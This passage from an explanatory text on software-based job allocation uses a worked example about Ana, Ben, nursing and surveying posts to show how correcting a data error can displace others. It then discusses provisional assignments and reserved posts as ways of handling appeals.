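Other corrections would change the assignment. Suppose the software read the licence correctly but credited Ana with a surveying course she never took, and her true surveying score is 4. Putting her in nursing and Ben in surveying now gives the higher total, 12 against 11. But Ben would have to give up the nursing post he already has for a job he is predicted to do badly, although nobody made a mistake about him, so he should have a chance to respond before the appeals body decides.

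In a match with thousands of people, correcting one assignment could change many others. An allocator could limit the disruption by publishing provisional assignments and hearing appeals before anyone starts work. It could also keep some posts open for people who win appeals later. A spare nursing post would let Ana move without displacing Ben, but the hospital would be short of a nurse until the appeals were over, and the surveying post would be empty when she left.
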